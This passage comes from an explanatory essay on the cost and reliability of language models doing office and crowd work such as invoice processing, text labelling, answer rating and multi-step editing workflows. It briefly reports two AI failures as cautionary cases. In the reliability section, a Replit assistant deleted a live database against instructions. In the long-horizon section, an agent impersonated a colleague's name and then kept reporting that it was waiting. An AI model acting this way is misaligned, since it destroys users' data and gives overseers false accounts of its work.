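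Because the result depends so much on the reviewer, *READY or Not* (2026) measures the reliability of the agent and its human overseers together, under a stated policy for when people step in. It also adds the cost of the overseers to the cost of the agent.

### Errors that a company can predict

Two agents with the same error rate can be worth very different amounts. Suppose one always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, while a second has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds on all five attempts for 80% of the tasks and the second for only about 33%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats this share of tasks solved on every run as the measure of reliability, and the average success rate as a measure of capability. A company can learn which tasks the first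 agent fails and give them to people, but it has to check everything the second agent does.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of general research tasks, and from simulated customer service. The team scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task that a model always or never completes scores 1, and one that it completes half the time scores 0. The team also reworded the instructions, introduced faults in the tools, and asked the models how confident they were.

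Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The scores deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, so a model that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. A company that runs each invoice through a model once cares most about the error rate, so the more accurate new models are worth more to it than the small gain in reliability suggests.

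The confidence results matter most for escalation, which means passing an item from the model to a person. A model that is 90% confident about every invoice and gets 90% of them right is well calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which invoices to escalate. For that, the model has to be less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were noticeably better calibrated, and that they had generally become better at telling right answers from wrong ones in customer service but not on GAIA.

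In *Large language labor markets*, the essayist benn imagined in 2023 that cheap models would handle routine requests and escalate the rest to expensive ones. Zellinger and Thomson tested such an arrangement on mathematics questions, trying three models in the cheap role. The best was Llama 3.1 405B, which answered fewer questions correctly on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but was better at detecting its own mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have slightly inflated its results.

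Escalated items also cost more than average to handle. This would probably be true of the calls that Meta's imagined phone line passes to people. Suppose the clerk's average of $5 per invoice comes from 80 easy invoices at $2.50 and 20 difficult ones at $15. If the model processes the easy ones and escalates the rest, it handles 80% of the invoices but removes only 40% of the clerk's cost. The clerk's 2% error rate is also an average, and the rate is probably higher on the difficult invoices.

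### Errors that build up over many steps

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never corrects a mistake, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time, and a 69-step task succeeds less than half the time. If the model got 18% of invoices wrong and the other figures stayed the same, an invoice would cost over $20 even with the good check, compared with $8.08 for the clerk.

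The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once steps are very reliable, a slight gain greatly lengthens the tasks an agent can finish. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% extends the tasks an agent can finish half the time from about 69 steps to about 690. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a similar rule to time, under which an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

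Real agents can do better than the rule predicts, because they can notice and correct mistakes, or worse, because one mistake can lead to others. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, for which the rule predicts 33%. But the average for all ten models tested fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than the rule would predict for a typical model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the rule is a useful baseline and that long tasks tend to end either well or very badly.

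In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate the full records of 95 failed runs to find out how the failures began. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

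Because the study included only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover from errors, but it does suggest that a reviewer who sees only the final result finds errors late. Restarting from just before the error would have fixed 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have repeated the mistake because its plan or instructions were at fault. Checking after every step catches errors earlier, but twenty $1 checks cost four times as much as the clerk.

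### O-ring automation

Economists have a related theory about jobs in which every part has to go well, called the O-ring theory after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, the quality of the final product is the qualities of the individual tasks multiplied together, so one bad task ruins the whole product. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, some of which a machine could take over.

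aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step, and a small example shows how it works. A clerk has eight hours for four tasks and spends two hours on each, which gives each a quality of 1 and an output of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over one task, the clerk has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33 each, and the three multiplied together give 2.37. Total output therefore rises as long as the machine's quality is above 0.42, even though the clerk used to do that task at 1.

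The cost formula leaves out this gain because it values the clerk's freed time only at the clerk's wage. The gain exists only if extra time improves the remaining work. It might when a clerk is resolving a disputed delivery, but spending a third longer copying an invoice number doesn't make the result a third better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise when a machine takes over part of a job, and that scores that add up a job's exposed tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace.

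They also find that companies may do best to automate several tasks at once or none. Suppose, as aleximas does, that automating any one task costs $10 million. The company still needs the worker if nineteen other tasks remain, but it saves the whole wage if that task is the last one. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer and colleagues' theory of neighbouring steps, the gains may likewise come only when the model is good enough for a whole run of steps. A company that tests steps one at a time could therefore find no saving and reject automation, even if automating five steps together would save money.

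### Rare, large losses

An average loss of $500 per error can describe very different risks. The average is also about $500 if 999 errors in every 1,000 cost $100 and the other costs $400,000, perhaps because the company pays a fraudulent invoice. A company that processes 24,000 invoices a year with the model and the good check would let through about 192 errors a year and have roughly a 17% chance of a $400,000 loss. In most years it would see only the $100 errors and calculate a cost of $2.46 per invoice, although the true cost would be $5.66.

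A clerk and a model can both make ruinous mistakes, and the formula uses the same L for both, but a model's worst errors may be ones a person would rarely make. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also keeps its measures separate and has testers set a minimum for approval before the tests begin. A company could apply the same idea to invoices by requiring a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, regardless of the average cost.

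### Setup costs and volume

The formula also leaves out what a company pays to connect the model to its records, write instructions, and test the system before it handles the first item. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem for computer vision, software that interprets images. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80% of the vision tasks could technically be automated, but only 23% of worker tasks, measured by pay, were also worth automating. Most of the difference came from the cost of adapting a general system to each company's needs.

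Those systems needed more preparation than a language model does. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of software that helps wildlife biologists identify animals, which might have to distinguish 500 species. A language model can start from a page of written instructions, so the 23% figure is probably too low for office work today. The company must still connect the model to its records and test it on its own invoices.

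With the good check, the model saves $2.42 per invoice compared with the clerk. A company with 2,000 invoices a month would recover a setup cost of $100,000 in about 21 months. One with 200 a month would need 17 years, and would have replaced the system several times by then. A start-up that served a hundred such companies could divide the setup cost among them if it didn't have to rebuild the system for each one.

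## Labelling text and rating answers

A company that wants to know which of its 100,000 customer messages are complaints can fit the instructions on one page, and a single wrong label does almost no harm. Crowd workers did this kind of labelling for years, and since 2021 researchers have been giving it to language models too, so it is the most direct test of the comparison with Mechanical Turk. Rating answers is a closely related job. A person decides which of two chatbot replies is better, and AI companies use these choices to train the chatbot.

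### The first price comparisons

In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021), Wang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to label data for nine tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. A GPT-3 label cost as little as $0.002, compared with the team's estimate of $0.11 for a human label, which was based on Google's rates for labelling work. They then trained smaller models on these labels to do each task from then on, and measured how well those models performed.

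The small model for film reviews did as well when trained on $1.10 worth of GPT-3's labels as on $27.50 worth of human labels, because $1.10 pays for about 480 of GPT-3's cheapest labels but only ten human ones at $0.11 each. Across the tasks, the saving ranged from 50% to 96%. With a large budget, human labels gave better results because they contained fewer mistakes. GPT-3's least confident labels were also its least accurate, so the team tried having people redo those, an early form of escalation. The $0.11 price probably understates the cost of human labels, because they came from published datasets in which several people or an expert may have labelled each item.

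Zhao and colleagues, whose LMTurk treats models as crowd workers, copied the marketplace more closely. They showed a model a few examples of each category, as a requester would, and used five differently worded prompts to create five "workers". They chose each label by majority vote, then used the labels to train a model about a fifteenth of the size. On film reviews, the small model was almost as good as one trained on the correct labels. On most of the other tasks, it did worse than a small model trained on correct labels but better than one that learnt from its own guesses. Voting helped when the workers were already good. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best single worker did better than the vote. All five workers were the same model with different prompts, so they could easily make the same mistake.

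In the best-known comparison, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave 6,183 tweets and news articles to Mechanical Turk workers and to ChatGPT, with the same written instructions. One task was to say whether a tweet was about content moderation (social media companies' decisions about what users may post). Another was to choose among fourteen ways of framing a political issue. The team admitted only American workers whom Amazon classed as "Masters" and whose approval rate was above 90%. Political science students trained by the team supplied the reference answers.

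ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. However, the team measured accuracy by agreement with the students' labels, and scored only texts on which two students had agreed. This method left out the most ambiguous texts and made it impossible to outscore the students. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) contrasts the result with a study by Törnberg, in which GPT-4 beat both crowd workers and trained annotators. Törnberg asked for the party of each tweet's author, which is a matter of record, so a model could outscore the experts.

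### Why agreement is not accuracy

Gilardi and colleagues also measured how often two labels for the same text matched. Two crowd workers agreed 56% of the time, and two students agreed 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time, or 97% when the team reduced the randomness in its answers.

A high figure of this kind doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can be consistently wrong. When ChatGPT judged whether tweets from January 2023 were about content moderation, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. It often misjudged tweets about particular users being suspended, because the instructions gave no example of such a tweet.

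Agreement between people who work separately is better evidence, because they are less likely to make the same mistake by coincidence. Researchers often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and guessing gives about 0. The allowance for chance matters most when one category is rare. In one task from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three people agreed on 90% of the labels but had an alpha of only 0.37. Few of the texts had the feature they were looking for, so they would have agreed on most texts even by guessing.

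### How recent models compare with people

Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text was about taxes, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each question. The three of them, all doctoral students, labelled the texts separately. They gave the same instructions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

All the models except the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. On the seven questions where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and these models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven questions, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

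People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the clearer questions, the models matched the third student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Better instructions helped both people and models. Rewriting one study's vague instructions raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, though two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

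The team also paid 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts each. The workers agreed with the students clearly less than the models did, which confirms the 2023 result without treating the students' labels as correct. But the students had no training on these questions and never discussed difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more, and that the models might then fall short of it.

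Other kinds of label give less favourable results. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) used Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement for two labellers. Two people scored 0.87 with each other, while the large models scored between 0.73 and 0.79 against people. People therefore checked every transcript. The job took 24 hours, including 21 hours of checking, instead of an estimated 69. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied language that expresses judgements and attitudes. Neither people nor models agreed well enough for their labels to be used as training data. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a comparison by Bavaresco and colleagues of 11 models on 20 tasks. No model was best on every task, and the models' answers were closer to non-experts' answers than to experts'.

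### A test for replacing a human labeller

Since quality varies so much by task, a company needs a way to test a model on its own items. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that asks whether the model is as good a choice as hiring another person:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, chosen at random. The model labels them too.
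2. Set one person aside. For each item, see whether the model's label or that person's label matches more of the remaining people's labels. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Work out the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance.
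4. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than one person on 20, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. The model does at least as well as the person on 85% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 80%. With a ten-point allowance in its favour, the model wins the comparison.

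The allowance reflects the model's lower price. Calderon and colleagues set it at 10 points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts, who cost the most. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts it replaces. That suits a company trying to save money on low-value labels, but a hospital would probably want a smaller allowance.

They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was a task in which experts compared two conversations with chatbots. Results also differed within a single job. When labelling photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. A company should therefore test each question on a form separately.

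The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so alpha can fall by at most 0.03.

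The team ran this test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. Models passed in 35% of the combinations they tried, or 47% when the team chose the best prompt for each. Eleven of the 18 were small models that anyone can download, and these lowered the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 datasets, while two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on eight and nine of 17. Every model could replace a person in judging restaurant reviews, but none could on a dataset about loneliness. People had an alpha of 0.90 on that dataset, and replacing one of them with a model cut it to 0.61 at best.

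One dataset, a collection of small photographs, came with known answers, so the team could check whether the test worked. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that matched or beat people's accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Omar and colleagues found more failures than the political science results would suggest, partly because they included weaker models and a wider range of tasks. Models passed and failed at every level of human agreement, so a company can't predict whether a model will pass from how easy people find the task. Testing a model is cheap, because about 100 items are often enough and 300 human labels at $0.11 each cost $33. Having people label all 100,000 customer messages would cost $11,000 at that price, compared with less than $300 for ChatGPT at its 2023 price.

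Many researchers settle for a simpler check. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 of the responses that a model had labelled, and a second expert labelled 100 of those. For one label, the model's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, close to the experts' 0.54 with each other. This suggests the categories were hard to tell apart, but it doesn't make labels with that level of agreement safe to use.

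A model that fails at a whole labelling job may still do part of it. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, cites evidence from software engineering that models could replace 9% to 33% of the manual labelling without significantly changing agreement, if researchers used the model's confidence to decide which items to leave to people.

### How model labels can change a conclusion

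People often collect labels to compare two groups, such as complaints before and after a price rise. Even very accurate labels can make such a comparison wrong. Suppose two political parties each post 1,000 messages, and 20% of each party's messages mention the economy. A model labels all 2,000 messages correctly except for 50 from one party, which it wrongly marks as economic. Its labels are 97.5% accurate, yet they show 25% for one party and 20% for the other, a difference that would be statistically significant on a standard test.

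In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from a language model lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with the labels. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using several wordings of each prompt.

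About 31% of conclusions drawn from the best models' labels were wrong, and about 50% for the smallest models. With random labels, the rate would have been 53%. These rates average two kinds of error: finding a difference where the human labels showed none, and missing or reversing a difference they did show. Missed differences were more common. Some tasks had high error rates even when the model's labels scored above 0.93 on F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

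A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, some combination reversed its direction. Even among the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses. A manager at a company could similarly try several prompts and report the one that shows complaints falling. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

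The 31% figure needs some caution because the team counted a conclusion as changed whenever a result crossed the usual significance threshold, and results close to the threshold cross it easily. Error rates approached 70% near the threshold. The best models in the study were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may do better. But accuracy explained only a small part of the differences in risk, so a more accurate model won't necessarily solve the problem.

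### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

If a company only needs to know how many of its messages are complaints, it can have people label a small sample and use their labels to correct the model's count. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for this that makes no assumptions about the model's errors.

Suppose the model labels all 100,000 messages and marks 30% as complaints. The company then pays people to label 400 messages chosen at random. They find 100 complaints, or 25%. On the same 400 messages, the model missed eight of these complaints and wrongly marked 32 other messages, so its count was 124, or 31%. The model therefore overstates complaints by about six percentage points, and the company subtracts that from the full count:

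corrected share = 30% − (31% − 25%) = 24%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty in this estimate. It adds the uncertainty from the model's count, which is tiny for 100,000 messages, to the uncertainty about its average mistake, which depends on the size of the human sample. Applied to the example, it gives these results:

| Labels used | Estimated share of complaints | 95% margin of error |
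|---|---|---|
| Model only | 30% | ±0.3 points |
| 400 human labels only | 25% | ±4.2 points |
| Both, with the correction | 24% | ±3.1 points |

The model's own estimate looks the most precise because its margin of error doesn't account for the model's mistakes, but it is probably the furthest from the truth. The corrected estimate is more precise than the estimate from the human sample alone. Without the model, people would have to label about 770 messages to get the same margin as the corrected estimate.

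The number of human labels saved depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the method less efficient but not invalid. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method to give the model less weight when its labels are less informative, so the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of labels. In the example R² is about 0.58, so about 170 human labels combined with the model's labels would be as informative as 400 human labels alone.

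In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) reduce human labelling further by choosing which items people label. Their method uses the model's stated confidence to pick out the items it most likely mislabelled, then adjusts for the uneven sampling. It needed over 25% fewer human labels in each of three tests, on politeness, political stance and bias.

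*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes how Amazon used the method to judge how well a system ranked results. On public test data, adding a Claude model's judgements to 30 human labels reduced the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, by 21%. For a working product, 100 human labels and two hours of an expert's time were enough to pick the best of three versions. A trial with customers confirmed the choice, with daily sales about 4% higher.

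The method is reliable only if people label a random sample, or at least one in which the company knows each item's chance of selection. If they label only the messages that arrive on Mondays, the correction may be wrong for the rest of the week. The company must also not use the sample to train or adjust the model, since the model would then make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere. Finally, the human labels must be right. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) applies a similar correction, called design-based supervised learning, to comparisons between groups. It warns that the results can be sensitive to errors in the reference answers.

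When people disagree about what counts as a complaint, there may be no right answer to use for corrections. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range then. If 20% of messages are clearly complaints and another 10% could go either way, the share of complaints is between 20% and 30%. Checking where several models disagree can help people find the doubtful messages without reading the full set.

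Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections of this kind on their hypotheses. Both reduced false differences to the expected rate, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real ones. A correctly calculated margin of error is wide when the human sample is small, so in the complaints example, a real rise of two points would be too small to detect. Using 100 human labels and no model gave false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

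The correction also fixes only the total. The company knows that about 24% of its messages are complaints, but not which messages the model has mislabelled. If it uses the labels to decide who gets a reply, every mistake still affects a customer, so it has to rely on checking and escalation instead.

### Ratings used to train chatbots

A chatbot company comparing two answers has no reference answer to check them against, so it has to rely on somebody's preference. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such preferences for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the main model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This procedure is called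 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Two contractors agreed about which answer was better roughly 73% of the time.

Choosing between two answers has the same form as choosing between "Line A" and "Line B" in Lamprou's sorting tool, so a model can do it too. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used a model instead of people to rate harmfulness. Anthropic gave the model a request, two answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and the model chose between the answers. The list of principles, which Anthropic called a constitution, served the same purpose as the instructions a requester writes for crowd workers. Anthropic still used people's ratings for helpfulness.

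Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI ratings in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one version of a model on human preferences and another on an AI model's preferences, then had people compare each with a baseline version that had neither kind of training. For summaries of posts, people preferred the version trained on AI ratings to the baseline 71% of the time, and the version trained on human ratings 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. People judged 88% of answers from the version trained on AI ratings to be harmless, compared with 76% of answers from the version trained on human ratings.

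An AI rating cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's prices, while the team estimated from Google's price list that a human rating cost $0.67. At those rates, 100,000 ratings would cost $6,000 instead of $67,000. Even if the human estimate is far off, AI ratings would still be cheaper. The win rates are stronger evidence than agreement with human raters would be, because they measure the finished product. However, they cover only three tasks, and models have changed a great deal since.

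More recent tests show that a single rating may contain little information. Omar and colleagues had people choose between outputs from AI systems, mainly pictures, video and speech, and alpha was below 0.2 in most of the datasets. They advise against relying on their test when alpha is that low, since a model that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. On one dataset of written answers, people had an alpha of 0.28, and replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. A model can apparently do such a job about as well as another person, but a company may need several ratings of each pair, whether they come from people or models.

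### Biases in model raters

Averaging many ratings removes random mistakes but not preferences that the raters share. According to *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, model raters tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position (such as the first one shown), and answers that resemble their own.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because the company can ask twice with the order reversed. Lee and colleagues did this and averaged the results. Their smallest model chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, and their largest did so for 18%. Asking twice doubles the cost, but the $0.06 figure already includes both requests.

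A preference for length is harder to remove, because a longer answer is sometimes better. It also does more damage in training. A rater that slightly favours long answers will make a few wrong choices in a batch of ordinary labels, but a chatbot trained to score well with that rater can learn to make every answer longer.

A preference for familiar answers can affect tests of models as well as their training. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined grammar tests that pair an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. The tests became easier for models when a model, rather than people, checked the questions, presumably because it threw out some that models get wrong. A company that uses one model to write answers, check them and choose the test questions could therefore see its scores rise without any improvement a customer would notice.

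Some differences between human and model raters do little harm. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* cites a study in which a model gave lower scores than people on average. If the model is equally strict with every answer, it will still rank them correctly. But a school that passes everyone above 60% would fail more students if it used the model's scores.

AI companies still pay people when a model's preferences aren't enough to judge which answer is better. Anthropic and Lee's team both had people judge the chatbots they had trained with AI ratings. OpenAI had experienced professionals write the tasks for GDPval and compare the results, because an ordinary rater can tell which of two legal documents reads better but not which would hold up in court.

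## Crowd workflows rebuilt with language models

A requester can send each customer message to a different worker for labelling, because no label depends on the others. Editing a report is harder to divide because each sentence has to fit the ones around it, and workers paid a few cents to edit a whole report often did it badly. Researchers therefore designed crowd workflows, sequences of microtasks in which some workers continue or check others' work. Developers now arrange language models in similar sequences. The workflows got good results from unreliable workers partly because different people make different mistakes, which is much less true of language models.

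### Why one request failed

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-on for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to workers on Mechanical Turk. It had separate commands for having them shorten a passage, proofread it, or carry out another request from the writer, such as changing the tense.

Open-ended requests, such as the obvious one to edit a whole paragraph, produced poor results roughly 30% of the time. The team described two kinds of worker who caused trouble. The "Lazy Turker" did as little as possible. One of them, asked to proofread a school essay full of mistakes, corrected a single misspelt word. The "Eager Beaver" did too much, like the worker who was asked to reword a phrase and gave ten synonyms in a row. Workers also introduced mistakes, and one changed the essay to say that the novel *Of Mice and Men* was a film.

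Voting can correct errors in a batch of labels, but it doesn't work for edited paragraphs. Two people who edit the same paragraph rarely produce the same text, so a program has no matching answers to count.

### Find-Fix-Verify

Bernstein and colleagues split the job into three stages and gave each to different people. Kittur (2015) introduced a later version of their paper, which illustrates the stages with a paragraph that began "Soylent is a prototype crowdsourced word processing interface. It focuses on three main tasks":

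1. Find: ten workers each marked at least one part that could be shorter without changing the meaning. The program kept any part that at least two of them had marked, which here included the opening.
2. Fix: five workers saw that part highlighted and shortened it. They could read the whole paragraph but edit only the marked text. One merged the two sentences into "Soylent, a prototype crowdsourced word processing interface, focuses on three tasks". Others made slips, such as "Soylent is, a prototype".
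3. Verify: five new workers saw the rewrites in random order. Each picked out at least one with serious errors of style and at least one that changed the meaning. The program dropped any that a majority rejected.

The writer then moved a slider to choose a length, and the program combined the surviving edits to match it.

A lazy worker who both finds and fixes errors will choose the easiest one. When finding and fixing are separate stages, that worker has to work on a part that other people chose. The split also means the program can group rewrites that address the same problem, so that workers can vote on them. Workers were not allowed to verify a paragraph they had helped to fix.

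Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average and left the texts at 78% to 90% of their original length. It took about two minutes of work and 18.5 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. Of 126 suggested edits, 37 were ungrammatical. The verifiers removed 19 of these but also 15 good ones, so the share of ungrammatical edits fell only from 29% to 20%.

The results for proofreading were more encouraging. The crowd caught 33 of 49 errors and Word's grammar checker caught 15. Together they caught 40, because people and software tended to notice different errors.

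The workflow had trouble with edits that depended on each other. In one technical passage, two workers shortened matching parts of a sentence in ways that no longer matched, because neither could see the other's edit. Splitting the job also frustrated skilled workers, who could have improved the whole paragraph at once.

### The same workflows with models

In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had students rebuild published crowd workflows with language models. The models could do some of the crowd's work, but success varied with the skills each stage required, how people exchanged information with the model, and how well the student understood what models can do. A failed stage may therefore reflect the student's design as much as the model's ability.

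Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) report in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* that the students' work included three versions of Find-Fix-Verify. Students had mixed preferences when they compared the shortened texts with the results of a single plain request. Models tended to need more explicit instructions than crowd workers did. A web form can force a person to tick one of three boxes, but the students had to describe the required format to the model in words. Wu and colleagues suggest giving a model the stages it does well and leaving the rest to people.

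Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt three workflows with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and recorded what they had to change. In their version of Soylent, the model did poorly when asked to edit, merge and delete in one request, so they used a separate request for each. The model sometimes marked phrases in the Find stage that weren't in the text, and it also altered quotations. The team added ordinary code to check that each marked phrase existed, that its replacement was shorter, and that every quotation was unchanged.

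An average run of the rebuilt workflow took 127 requests and 105 seconds. A single request took nine seconds, while the original crowd had needed at least 44 minutes. The rebuilt workflow was better than a single request at making small cuts to a long text and kept more of the writer's own voice, but it was worse at merging sentences. Separate edits still left abrupt transitions, as they had when people made them. Putting all three stages into one request took 43 seconds and gave results closer to the full workflow's, though not as good.

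Another of the three workflows sorts a list of items into a tree of categories. When asked to do this in a single request, GPT-3.5 left out at least one item in 84% of attempts and invented 51 items over 129 attempts. The workflow did neither, because a program kept the list and asked the model about one item at a time. This took about 18,900 requests and 44 minutes, compared with 24 seconds for the single request. The model put items in the wrong category about as often either way, so the main gains were a complete list and a more detailed tree.

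The third workflow improves a short story through rounds of suggestions. Crowd workers' suggestions varied because they came from different people. GPT-3.5 kept offering generic advice such as "Add more detail to the story", and telling it which suggestions to avoid seemed to make the repetition worse. The team had to add separate checks for repeated and generic suggestions, and only 57 of 100 suggestions passed. Crowd raters still preferred the imagery, originality and style of the finished stories to those of stories produced with a single request.

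### Crowdsourcing methods for sorting and matching

Parameswaran, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering via Declarative Crowdsourcing*, applied methods from crowd work to jobs with more definite answers. They had GPT-3.5 rank 20 ice cream flavours by how chocolatey they were and compared the results with a human ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Asking for the whole list in one request scored 0.53, and asking for a rating of each flavour scored 0.55. Comparing every pair, where Lamprou's sorting tool compares only some, scored 0.74. The 190 comparisons used about 85 times as much text as the single request.

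They also tested GPT-3.5 on finding duplicate records, the problem that led Amazon to build Mechanical Turk. It compared pairs of academic citations and found only 50% of the duplicates. They then added comparisons with similar citations, and if GPT-3.5 matched citation A with B and B with C, they counted A and C as duplicates even if it had said they weren't. This raised the share of duplicates found to 59%, while the share of matches that were correct fell only from 95% to 92%.

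To fill in missing values, a simple program looked up the three most similar records and used their value if all three agreed. Otherwise, it asked a language model. This halved the amount of text the model had to process. When the requests included examples, accuracy stayed the same for restaurant records and fell from 92% to 88% for product records.

These tests used models from 2023, and newer ones would probably need less help with a list of 20 flavours. The logic of the duplicate rule and the saving from a cheap first step don't depend on the model. A further proposal, to estimate each model's accuracy without reference answers, is more doubtful. It relies on how often several models agree, and assumes that each answers independently. If they share mistakes, the method counts their agreement on wrong answers as evidence of accuracy.

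### What a vote is worth

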